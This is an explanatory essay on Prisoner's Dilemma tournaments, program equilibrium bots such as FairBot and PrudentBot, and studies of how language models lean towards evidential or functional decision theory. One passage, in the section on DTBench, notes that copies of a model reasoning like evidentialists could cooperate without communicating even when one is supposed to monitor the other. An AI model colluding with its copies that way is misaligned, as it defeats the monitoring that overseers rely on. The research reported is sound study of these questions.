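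Harper and colleagues also trained strategies to take over a population. They used a Moran process, in which a player reproduces with a probability that depends on its score, and its copy replaces another player picked at random. This repeats until only one strategy remains. Two of the resulting strategies were among the fifteen with the most wins in the big tournament, with about 136 and 138 wins, but not among the fifteen highest scorers. This fits the idea that relative score matters more in such populations. But these strategies also had the advantage of starting with a "handshake", a fixed series of moves by which copies can recognise each other.

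A team from the University of Southampton used handshakes to win a 2004 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Entrants could submit several programs, and the team submitted 60. When two of the team's programs recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. The programs assigned to cooperate with teammates defected against outsiders to keep the outsiders' scores down. The team took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

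The plan worked because the organisers ranked programs individually. When one program sacrifices itself to a teammate, the pair earns 5 points a round instead of the 6 it would earn by cooperating, so the team's total falls. If the organisers had ranked teams by their average score, the sacrifices would have counted against Southampton. The result also didn't show that the winning programs could do well on their own, since an identical program without 59 teammates would have faced no opponents designed to lose to it.

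### Axelrod's second tournament, 25,000 times over

Axelrod ran his second tournament only once, although many of the programs in it made random choices. Knight and colleagues got the surviving code for the entries working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the time. A program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so it could easily have won Axelrod's single run and become famous instead. Borufsen's program resembles tit for tat, but it tries to break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting. Knight and colleagues also found a bug in the program that had originally come second, and it came twelfth once the bug was corrected.

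Tit for tat was hard to beat as long as most of the opponents came from Axelrod's original field. Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies in every possible combination, and tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time. Programs in the original field cooperated unusually often, in 75% of their moves on average. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and sent in programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. In a much more varied field of 272 strategies, trained strategies took most of the top places, and the best of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th.

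Small mistakes also hurt tit for tat. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round and the first retaliates in the round after that. They go on taking turns, averaging 2.5 points each instead of 3. A second accident can leave them both defecting, for 1 point each. If mistakes keep happening over a very long match, the players spend equal time in all four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points, the same as two players tossing coins. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1% chance of flipping, tit for tat fell below Borufsen's program, which came tenth.

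### Which of Axelrod's lessons survive?

Glynatsi and colleagues tested Axelrod's advice on a much larger scale in 2024. They ran 45,600 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies, varying the match length and whether players made mistakes (noise). They ranked strategies by average score, not by matches won. No strategy did best in every kind of tournament. A strategy designed to cope with noise had a median finish of first place in tournaments with up to 10% noise, but several trained strategies did better in tournaments without noise.

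They then looked for features that successful strategies shared. Together with the results from Harper and Knight, their findings suggest the following revisions:

| Axelrod's advice | How it has held up |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Partly: top scorers don't try to beat everyone, but they do exploit weak opponents |
| Be nice | Yes, in long matches or where there are no mistakes |
| Reciprocate | Yes, with more forgiveness where mistakes happen and less in short matches |
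| Don't be too clever | No: complicated trained strategies are often the best |

The first revision is the most surprising, since Glynatsi and colleagues advise players to "be a little envious". They found that strategies tended to rank higher the more closely their behaviour resembled a zero-determinant strategy. This is only a correlation, and they aren't advising players to aim for a lead. Full extortioners do badly on points, as EXTORT-2 did. The most likely explanation is that the best strategies exploit opponents who let them and cooperate with opponents who would retaliate. Axelrod's warning therefore still applies to anyone who tries to win every match.

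Axelrod may have seen cleverness as a mistake because his tournaments offered few chances to benefit from it. Most of the programs were nice and quick to retaliate, so a player who tried to exploit them usually provoked them. Some of the more elaborate original entries did well once Knight and colleagues added mistakes and a wider range of opponents.

Glynatsi and colleagues add that a strategy should adapt to the other players. In most kinds of tournament, the winners cooperated about as often as the average player in the same field. A strategy with a fixed level of generosity can therefore win in one field and do poorly in another. An entrant who doesn't know the field in advance needs a strategy that can learn about it during matches, and that strategy may lose points in every round it uses to test an opponent.

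## What counts as winning when programs can read each other?

A player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has to play several rounds to learn about her opponent, but a program that can read its opponent's code can base its move on that code even in a single round. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code as input and then outputs a move.

In an ordinary one-shot dilemma, causalists defect because their move can't affect the other player's. In a program game, the program you submit can affect the other program's move, so even a causalist has a reason to submit one that cooperates with the right opponents. She has the same kind of reason to commit to taking only one box before Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast. But people who agree on this can still disagree about which program to submit.

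### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, such that nobody can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own program. His main example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is very short:

If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Two players who submit this program get 3 points each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Joint cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it never is in the ordinary one-shot game. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and credits earlier versions to J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee.

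Equilibrium is a weak test of a program because many outcomes pass it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs like CliqueBot can support any payoffs the players could reach by their moves, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure if the others did their worst to her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1 point. In Daniel Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the customary payoffs, they average 1.8 and 3.8 points. The worse-off player can't gain by submitting a different program, because she would then get at most 1. This would be true even if the other player cooperated only a third of the time.

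CliqueBot is also fragile. It compares texts, so two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra space or phrases the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Two people who had the same idea separately would almost certainly write it differently. You could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but then you would have to work out in advance which ones deserve cooperation.

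### How two FairBots cooperate

Your program could also run the other one and copy its move, but two such programs would run each other forever. Barasz and colleagues instead use a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. These axioms are enough because logicians can translate claims about programs into claims about numbers.

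This looks just as circular, since each FairBot has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. A theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955 resolves the problem. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof, then the statement does have a proof. This is surprising because a system of axioms like arithmetic can't prove in general that everything it proves is true.

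Now take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate itself. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and you can prove this much just by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof. Both FairBots find it and cooperate. In symbols, let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates, B that the second does, and □A that A has a proof:

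□A → B and □B → A (from the code)

□(A and B) → (A and B) (from the line above)

A and B (by Löb's theorem)

The usual proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Here it would be "If this sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Suppose it has a proof. Then you can also prove that it has one, and combining the two proofs gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, so they do. This shows that if the sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate, which is the sentence itself. The sentence therefore has a proof, so both FairBots cooperate.

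Two FairBots cooperate because they look for proofs of cooperation, though it might seem that they could just as consistently defect. Oesterheld points out that the labels "cooperate" and "defect" play no part in the logic. A program that defected if it could prove that its opponent defects, and cooperated otherwise, would defect against its own copy by the same argument.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A program that defects against FairBot gets only 1 point, because FairBot can't prove that it cooperates. Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots cooperate even when written in different programming languages, because the proofs are about what a program does, not how its code looks. A real program must stop searching for proofs at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*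 (2016), by Andrew Critch, extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, so FairBots that search far enough still cooperate.

### FairBot, PrudentBot and three ways to win

Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot too generous because it cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

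PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats a third program. If PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so a program that considered only how its opponent treats it could not distinguish them. Barasz and colleagues prove that any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

For this check, PrudentBot also has to assume, as an extra axiom, that the axioms of arithmetic don't contradict each other, which those axioms can't prove. Without this assumption, PrudentBot can't rule out that FairBot would find a false proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so cooperate with it.

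With the customary payoffs, the programs score as follows. Each row shows the points that one program gets against each opponent, including a copy of itself:

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

One possible win condition is never being exploited, which means never cooperating while the opponent defects. FairBot and PrudentBot both meet it if the axioms they use prove only true statements, because they cooperate only after proving that their opponents will. But DefectBot also meets it, and it gets only 1 point against any opponent that can tell it always defects.

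If winning means reaching joint cooperation wherever possible, FairBot does better than PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates with every program in the table that will cooperate with it, while PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

A LessWrong commenter proposed a more demanding aim: to exploit every opponent that can be exploited and reach joint cooperation with the rest. PrudentBot does this against all four programs in the table. The choice between FairBot and PrudentBot depends partly on whose payoff counts, because defecting against CooperateBot raises PrudentBot's own score from 3 to 5 but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5.

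### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues think people sympathise with CooperateBot because they imagine it as a trusting person. They suggest thinking of a cold virus instead. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, with a small chance of causing a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This can be written as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Barasz and colleagues add that it would be different if the virus could predict your behaviour and respond to it.

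Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise when someone who understands program games might have written it. That person could randomly submit either CooperateBot or a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. When your program faces CooperateBot, it may then be in a simulation that the second program is running to test it. Filan answers that people do submit naive programs in practice, and that a good player would want to exploit them. Oesterheld agrees that in a tournament you should mostly try to exploit them.

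PrudentBot also doesn't exploit everyone it could. It checks whether its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, rather than whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. A program could exploit JustBot by cooperating with that particular FairBot and defecting against everyone else. But JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 3 points instead of 5.

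No program can do best against every opponent. For example, a punisher could cooperate only with programs that it can prove cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 3 points against this punisher, and PrudentBot gets 1. A program has to defect against CooperateBot to get the full 5 points from it, but then the punisher defects and the program gets at most 1.

Judging programs only by their behaviour doesn't remove the problem. Barasz and colleagues consider a large class of programs that, like FairBot and PrudentBot, decide by proving things about how their opponents behave. If two programs in the class act differently against even one member, some other member cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. They still think PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet, since nobody has much reason to write a punisher. That depends on which opponents are common,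 because PrudentBot scores 2 points more than FairBot against CooperateBot and 2 points less against the punisher. It comes out ahead if CooperateBots are more common than punishers.

### Running the other program instead

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do, although anyone with a copy can run it.

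In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld found a simple way to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. Every program further up the chain copies this move, so both players cooperate. The program resembles tit for tat, but it copies the opponent's move from a simulation instead of from the previous round.

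If ε is 1%, the chain contains 99 simulations on average. Filan thought this was wasteful, and Oesterheld agreed but suggested that a program could sometimes recognise the pattern and skip to the end. Running time matters more if payoffs shrink as programs take longer. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* studies this case and still finds a wide range of equilibria.

Oesterheld's program is very slightly exploitable. With ε at 1%, DefectBot averages 1.04 points against it, while the program averages 0.99. It therefore fails the strictest version of the first win condition, which FairBot passes, though DefectBot would have got almost three times as much by cooperating. Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with CooperateBot.

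Proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other. Oesterheld, who wrote *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), explained this to Filan using a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". It can easily prove this about a simulation-based program that copies its moves, so both cooperate.

With three players, each program has to run two others, so each simulation starts almost two more on average and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers. If the first number is below ε, a program makes its opening move and stops. Otherwise, it runs the other programs on the same list with the first number removed. All the simulations therefore stop at the same number on the list. The programs can also look back over several simulated rounds,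 as players do in a repeated game. With a shared list, they can reach any payoffs the players could achieve by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets more than she would if the others punished her.

Without a shared list, punishment is harder to coordinate. Suppose a third player, Alice, defects with a small probability. One opponent's simulation may show her defecting while the other's shows her cooperating. Only the first opponent then punishes her, which may not be enough to deter her. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria in this case. But to share a list, the players have to agree on which list to use and how to read it. That brings back some of CliqueBot's fragility, although the programs still stop if the players choose slightly different values of ε.

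### The LessWrong tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong for programs that could read each other. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. A program had ten seconds to choose a move, and the entry with the most points won half a bitcoin.

Margaret Sy won with 39 points. Her program ignored its opponent's code and defected at random 80% of the time. The second- and third-place programs also ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Random programs are hard to predict, because one may cooperate when its opponent simulates it and then defect in the actual match.

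Luck also helped. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, all three averaged about 26, and Sy's program came third with an average of about 35. A program by an entrant called Quinn came first, with an average of about 37. It cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. The program that came second had defected in every match of the original tournament.

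Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program that simulated it might run out of time and score nothing. Quinn would still get 1 point from such a match, the same as from joint defection. The delay therefore only lowered other players' scores, which made sense because the prize went to the highest scorer.

Fear of punishers affected how people played. Quinn's program cooperated with unconditional cooperators to try to trick programs that tested for this. Another entrant based a program loosely on PrudentBot but removed the rule for exploiting CooperateBot, because it would have provoked such programs. The entrant regretted this when the tournament turned out to include three unconditional cooperators. The program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other programs, and it scored 25, so the tournament gives little evidence of how well a working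 PrudentBot would have done.

Filan entered a later tournament in which people could submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. He realised afterwards that he should have submitted two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else, and then bet on the third.

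## What do current language models treat as winning?

Someone who enters a program in a tournament decides what it should aim for. Nobody writes a decision theory into a language model, which learns to produce text from enormous amounts of text. Yet a model can read a description of Newcomb's problem or the Prisoner's Dilemma, reason about it in writing and choose. Researchers study these choices by asking models what to do in Newcomb-like problems, where a choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, and by having models play each other for points.

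### What would CDT do, and what would you do?

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench. Its capability questions test whether a model understands the theories, for example by asking what CDT recommends. These have right answers, so a model should say that CDT recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes even if the model itself would take only one. The attitude questions ask what the model would choose when CDT and EDT disagree. Because there is no agreed right answer, researchers count how often the model's choice matches EDT's recommendation.

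One attitude question is a version of XOR blackmail in which the blackmailer demands $100 million and a $150 million scandal replaces the termites. As in the original problem, an evidentialist pays and a causalist refuses.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the capability questions also tended to favour EDT. They have since compared developers, using DTBench's own capability score and a general one called TextArena. In the table, 1 means that the preference for EDT rises in a perfectly straight line with the other measure, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

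| Correlation of favouring EDT with | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

The correlation with DTBench capability is 0.80 across all developers and 0.78 without Anthropic. The trend is therefore not limited to Anthropic's models, though it is much tighter among them.

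Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same link. Anthropic had already found it when testing Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also found that models understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often when they used more computation on each answer. Oesterheld's team looked for a similar effect on attitudes in the most recent models, but the results were too noisy to show much.

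Anthropic runs the test because future models may have to deal with copies of themselves. Copies that reason like evidentialists could cooperate without communicating, which would be a problem if one was supposed to monitor the other. Training could also move models towards CDT, because many training methods reinforce the actions that cause a model to get a high reward. Mallen argued in 2026 that reward-seeking models will probably behave like causalists. The DTBench trend is in the opposite direction, but it doesn't refute him, because a model's answers to puzzles may differ from what it does in pursuit of a reward.

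Nobody knows what causes the trend. Using groups of questions about the same scenario, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether all models lean equally towards EDT and the more capable ones just make fewer mistakes in acting on it. If that were the whole explanation, a model's overall capability would not help predict its choice in a scenario once you knew how well it understood that scenario. They found that overall capability still helped.

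Another possibility is that Anthropic trains its models on text influenced by LessWrong, where many people reject CDT, and that other developers then train theirs on Claude's output. A third is that models learn to favour EDT when developers train several of them together. The correlations don't show which explanation is right. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the preference for EDT as well as capability does, so anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next could also explain the preference.

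### Do the models prefer EDT or FDT?

A model that followed FDT perfectly would also get a high EDT score, because the two theories recommend the same answer to almost every question in DTBench. They differ on cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, but DTBench contains only a few of these. It also has very few problems like the smoking lesion, since evidentialists dispute what their theory recommends there.

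Anthropic therefore read what Mythos 5 wrote while answering. At its highest effort setting, the model mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions. In 102 of them, it worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Answers | Times it chose FDT's option |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT and not EDT | 12 | 10 |

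A strict causalist would have chosen differently in the 90 cases, and a strict evidentialist in the 10. FDT fits 100 of the 102 cases. This count relies on the model's own answers about what FDT recommends, since no expert has labelled the questions, and only 12 of the cases distinguish FDT from EDT. But it agrees with models' answers to direct questions, which usually favor FDT or an updateless theory over ordinary EDT.

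In the scandal case, Mythos 5 refused to pay and dismissed the evidentialist's payment as "managing the news". It also identified the problem as XOR blackmail, noted that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and called refusal the "expected answer". Anthropic accepts that the model may have been responding partly to being tested. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a real letter that looked nothing like the published example.

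The same doubt affects Newcomb's problem. In a separate test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. More philosophers choose two boxes than one, so its first answer may have just repeated professional opinion. Or the second prompt may have hinted that the unpopular answer was wanted. Either way, a single question isn't enough to establish what the model treats as winning.

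Oesterheld's team also examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. They set aside questions that also test something besides decision theory. In one of these, an assistant notices that Alice's program will make an AI agent behave more like a causalist, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as the causalist answer, but someone could give it because they don't think assistants have such a duty.

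This left 17 questions. FDT's updateless way of scoring could explain the disagreement in only two. In 13, FDT and EDT recommend the same option, so Opus 4.7 was departing from both. One of the 13 resembled the smoking lesion, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. Oesterheld's team, however, thinks both theories permit smoking once you allow for the tickle defence. A preference for FDT may describe Mythos 5 well, but it doesn't account for most of what Opus 4.7 did.

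The team plans to add questions that measure updatelessness separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has no section on decision theory.

### Telling a model how similar its partner is

A model gains or loses nothing by stating an opinion about Newcomb's problem, so it is useful to see what models do when they have points to gain. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, meaning that, given the same strategic problem, the two would reason and reach conclusions alike to that degree. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also told each model that the other agent could see this too, and that both were independently trying to maximise their own points.

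This last instruction tells the model to pursue its own points, so the experiment can show which way of doing so the model favors. Evidentialists and causalists disagree about which way is best. The experiment can't show whether, without the instruction, the model would pursue its own points, its lead or the total for the pair.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, they behaved as follows:

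| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

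The six models that ended up always cooperating began doing so at scores between 60% and 80%. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so small differences between neighbouring scores mean little. Kundu and colleagues also chose fairly cheap models and ran them at low reasoning effort. These choices matter most for the exceptions. On DTBench, the more capable Claude models are the ones that favour EDT, so a larger Claude might well behave differently from Haiku.

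Kundu and colleagues then had another model search the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. In every condition, all the players gave weight to maximising their own payoff. As the score rose, more of them added Hofstadter's superrational argument that similar players will reach the same decision, and it appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. They seldom mentioned the two players' combined payoff. So when these models cooperate, they give an evidentialist reason in writing rather than sympathy for the other player. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced a choice, but here it fits the choices well.

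### What does "60% similar" mean?

The models did not all use the score in the same way. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as a causalist would, so it defected even against a partner that was 100% similar. Others took the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. They then had to assume something about what the partner would do otherwise. Most often they assumed that it would defect, and occasionally that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. If x is the score as a fraction and p is a fixed chance that the partner cooperates, the three readings give these results with the experiment's payoffs:

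| How you read the score | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Cooperate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner copies you, or else defects | 2x | 1 | x is above 50% |
| The partner copies you, or else does the opposite | 2x | 3 − 2x | x is above 75% |
| Your choice makes no difference to p | 2p | 1 + 2p | never |

Gemma could switch between readings from run to run. At a score of 60%, it calculated in some runs that cooperating was worth more, but in another it argued that a partner who reasoned as it did would also notice that defecting dominates, so both would defect. Similar reasoning can therefore support either move, as it did among Hofstadter's friends.

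Kundu and colleagues turned the most common reading into a solution concept called a similarity equilibrium. Suppose everyone in a symmetric game is following the same strategy and you consider switching to another. The other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy. The players are in equilibrium if no switch would raise your expected payoff. When b is 0, you assume you switch alone, and this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, you are playing an exact copy, and the only equilibrium is whichever shared strategy gives the highest payoff.

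With the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, start with two players who both cooperate and get 3 points each. If you switch to defecting, you expect

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b,

which is no better than 3 as long as b is at least 1/2. Now start with two players who both defect and get 1 point each. If you switch to cooperating, you expect

b × 3 + (1 − b) × 0 = 3b,

which is no better than 1 as long as b is at most 1/3. When b is between 1/3 and 1/2, a cooperator would gain by switching to defection and a defector would gain by switching to cooperation, so neither outcome is stable.

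These thresholds apply if players can only switch outright. The definition also lets them randomise, which makes both joint cooperation and joint defection harder to sustain. Suppose both players cooperate and you consider defecting once in a hundred games. You gain 2 points each time you defect, but your partner now also defects in b out of a hundred games, and you lose 3 points each time. The two of you will almost never defect in the same game, so defecting raises your score unless b is at least 2/3. If you both defect and you consider cooperating once in a hundred games, you lose 1 point each time you cooperate and gain 4 each time your partner does, so joint defection lasts only while b is at most 1/4.

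| Customary payoffs | Outright switches only | Randomised switches too |
|---|---|---|
| Joint defection is stable | up to b = 1/3 | up to b = 1/4 |
| Joint cooperation is stable | from b = 1/2 | from b = 2/3 |

In the gap between 1/4 and 2/3, both players cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b) in equilibrium, which is 2/3 when b = 1/2. The gap disappears with the payoffs in the experiment, where cooperating always loses you 1 point and gives the other player 2. Joint defection is then stable up to b = 1/2 and joint cooperation from b = 1/2, whether or not players can randomise.

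Even 2/3 is lower than the 5/7 that an evidentialist needed for the same payoffs when her partner matched her choice with probability q. With q, a partner who doesn't match her does the opposite, whereas with b he keeps doing what both of them were doing before. A pair who already cooperate therefore need less similarity to keep cooperating.

The concept predicts some of the models' behaviour quite well. At its highest reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply from defection to cooperation, as a player who calculated this way would. When the researchers gave each player 3 extra points if the other cooperated, the predicted threshold fell from 50% to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behaviour. When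 the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, the models generally made up their own numbers and proceeded as before.

Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of what models do and don't claim that ideal players should do the same. In some games, it has no equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1. A causalist will also reject it because it counts her partner's switch as a result of her own switch.

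### Similarity scores that mean nothing

An evidentialist should cooperate only if the score is evidence of how her partner will choose. To test whether models make this distinction, Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, a personality test, a very difficult academic exam, Newcomb-like problems, and coin tosses and die rolls. The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the source was.

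Models that responded to the similarity score cooperated about as much whichever test it came from, and Gemini and Claude cooperated even when it came from coin tosses or dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, though DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the meaningless score reached 100%. In the original experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable.

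This weakens the case for calling the models evidentialists. Two agents whose coin tosses match have learned nothing about how either will play, so EDT gives them no more reason to cooperate than CDT does. A model that cooperates anyway may just be responding to the word "similar". Kundu and colleagues compare this with research showing that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

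Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) studied a simpler signal, in which a model is told only whether its partner will reach the same conclusion. They found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to share its reasoning, not on whether the partner was the same model. This is closer to what an evidentialist would care about. The results are compatible if models can distinguish shared reasoning from a shared name but accept without question a percentage described as measuring shared reasoning.

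Kundu and colleagues also computed real scores. In one version, they used a formula, usually the rate at which two models gave the same responses. In another, a model read its partner's answers and explanations and judged the similarity for itself, without seeing its own answers to the same questions. The models then played each other. Joint cooperation would have earned 2 points each and joint defection 1, and they averaged:

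| Source of the score | Calculated by formula | Judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Academic exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models gave very different answers to the exam, so the formula produced low similarity scores and almost all of them defected. After reading each other's explanations, they judged themselves much more alike and cooperated. Their payoffs rose, although their answers were no more similar than before.

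Whether that counts as winning depends on whose points you count. Kundu and colleagues rate a method by how much of the best possible joint total the models achieve, but they prompt each model to maximise its own points. If GPT 5.4 mini defected against everyone and the other four always cooperated, the five models would average 1.8 points. The best version, in which models judged each other's explanations on the personality test, also averaged 1.8. GPT 5.4 mini would average 3 points and each cooperator 1.5, so the only model lowering the joint total would have done best at what it was prompted to do.

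### Repeated games between models

The instruction in the prompt matters even more when two models play repeatedly, because scoring as many points as possible calls for a different strategy from merely finishing ahead of the other player. If models are told to maximise their points, the results show how well they pursue a goal someone else chose.

Repetition is also one of the methods in CoopEval, a framework by Tewolde and others (2026) for comparing ways to get models to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues used it to compare their similarity scores with the other methods. Scores calculated from the moral dilemmas or the personality test came second, just above a method that uses a mediator. When models judged similarity themselves, the method ranked anywhere from first, alongside binding contracts, to fourth, between reputation and repetition. These comparisons are rough, because the two studies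 tested different models. Similarity also isn't a substitute for repetition, because a causalist may have a reason to cooperate in a repeated game but gets none from a similarity score.

Meulemans and colleagues (2026) combine the two. Their models aren't given a similarity score and must infer how similar they are from their past interactions before a final decision, which avoids the problem of a score with no basis. In a repeated game, it is easy to confuse cooperation from fear of retaliation with cooperation from treating one's own choice as evidence about a partner's. A player that knows a decision is the last has no retaliation to fear, so if it still cooperates, it may be treating its choice as evidence, though it could also be repaying earlier cooperation.

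### Changing the words or the game

Kundu and colleagues had to rewrite their prompt several times. In the first version, they told the model only that it was X% similar to its opponent. Some models interpreted this as similarity in style or values, some as the chance that the answers were correlated, and others as the chance that both answers came from the same distribution. These interpretations can call for different moves, so an average over them would not have measured any one way of deciding. They added detail until most models interpreted the similarity as being about how the two agents make decisions.

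Some models played differently when told how different their partner was instead of how similar, although 10% different means the same as 90% similar. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini played much as before, but DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, Claude Haiku stopped cooperating, and Gemma cooperated only with a partner that was 0% different. A player with a settled standard for winning would not have changed its move, so the words' connotations seem to have partly influenced Gemma and Claude Haiku. Calling a game the Wall Street Game or the Community Game had a similar effect on people, though the name could reasonably have changed what those players expected of each other.

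Adding a third player made cooperation much rarer. In the public goods game, each of three players has one unit to keep or contribute, and the researchers multiply the contributions by 1.5 and divide them equally. If you withhold your unit, you gain half a unit, but you lose half a unit for each other player who withholds with you. With two others, the expected loss is b units, so joint contribution is stable when b is at least 1/2, just as in the two-player game. But only Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never went above 42%, and Claude Haiku never contributed.

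Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of the other players has a 50% chance of following you, there is only a 25% chance that both will. That may have deterred the models, but it shouldn't deter a player who wants the highest average payoff. One follower is worth exactly half as much as two, so the expected gain is the same as if there were a 50% chance that both followed and a 50% chance that neither did.

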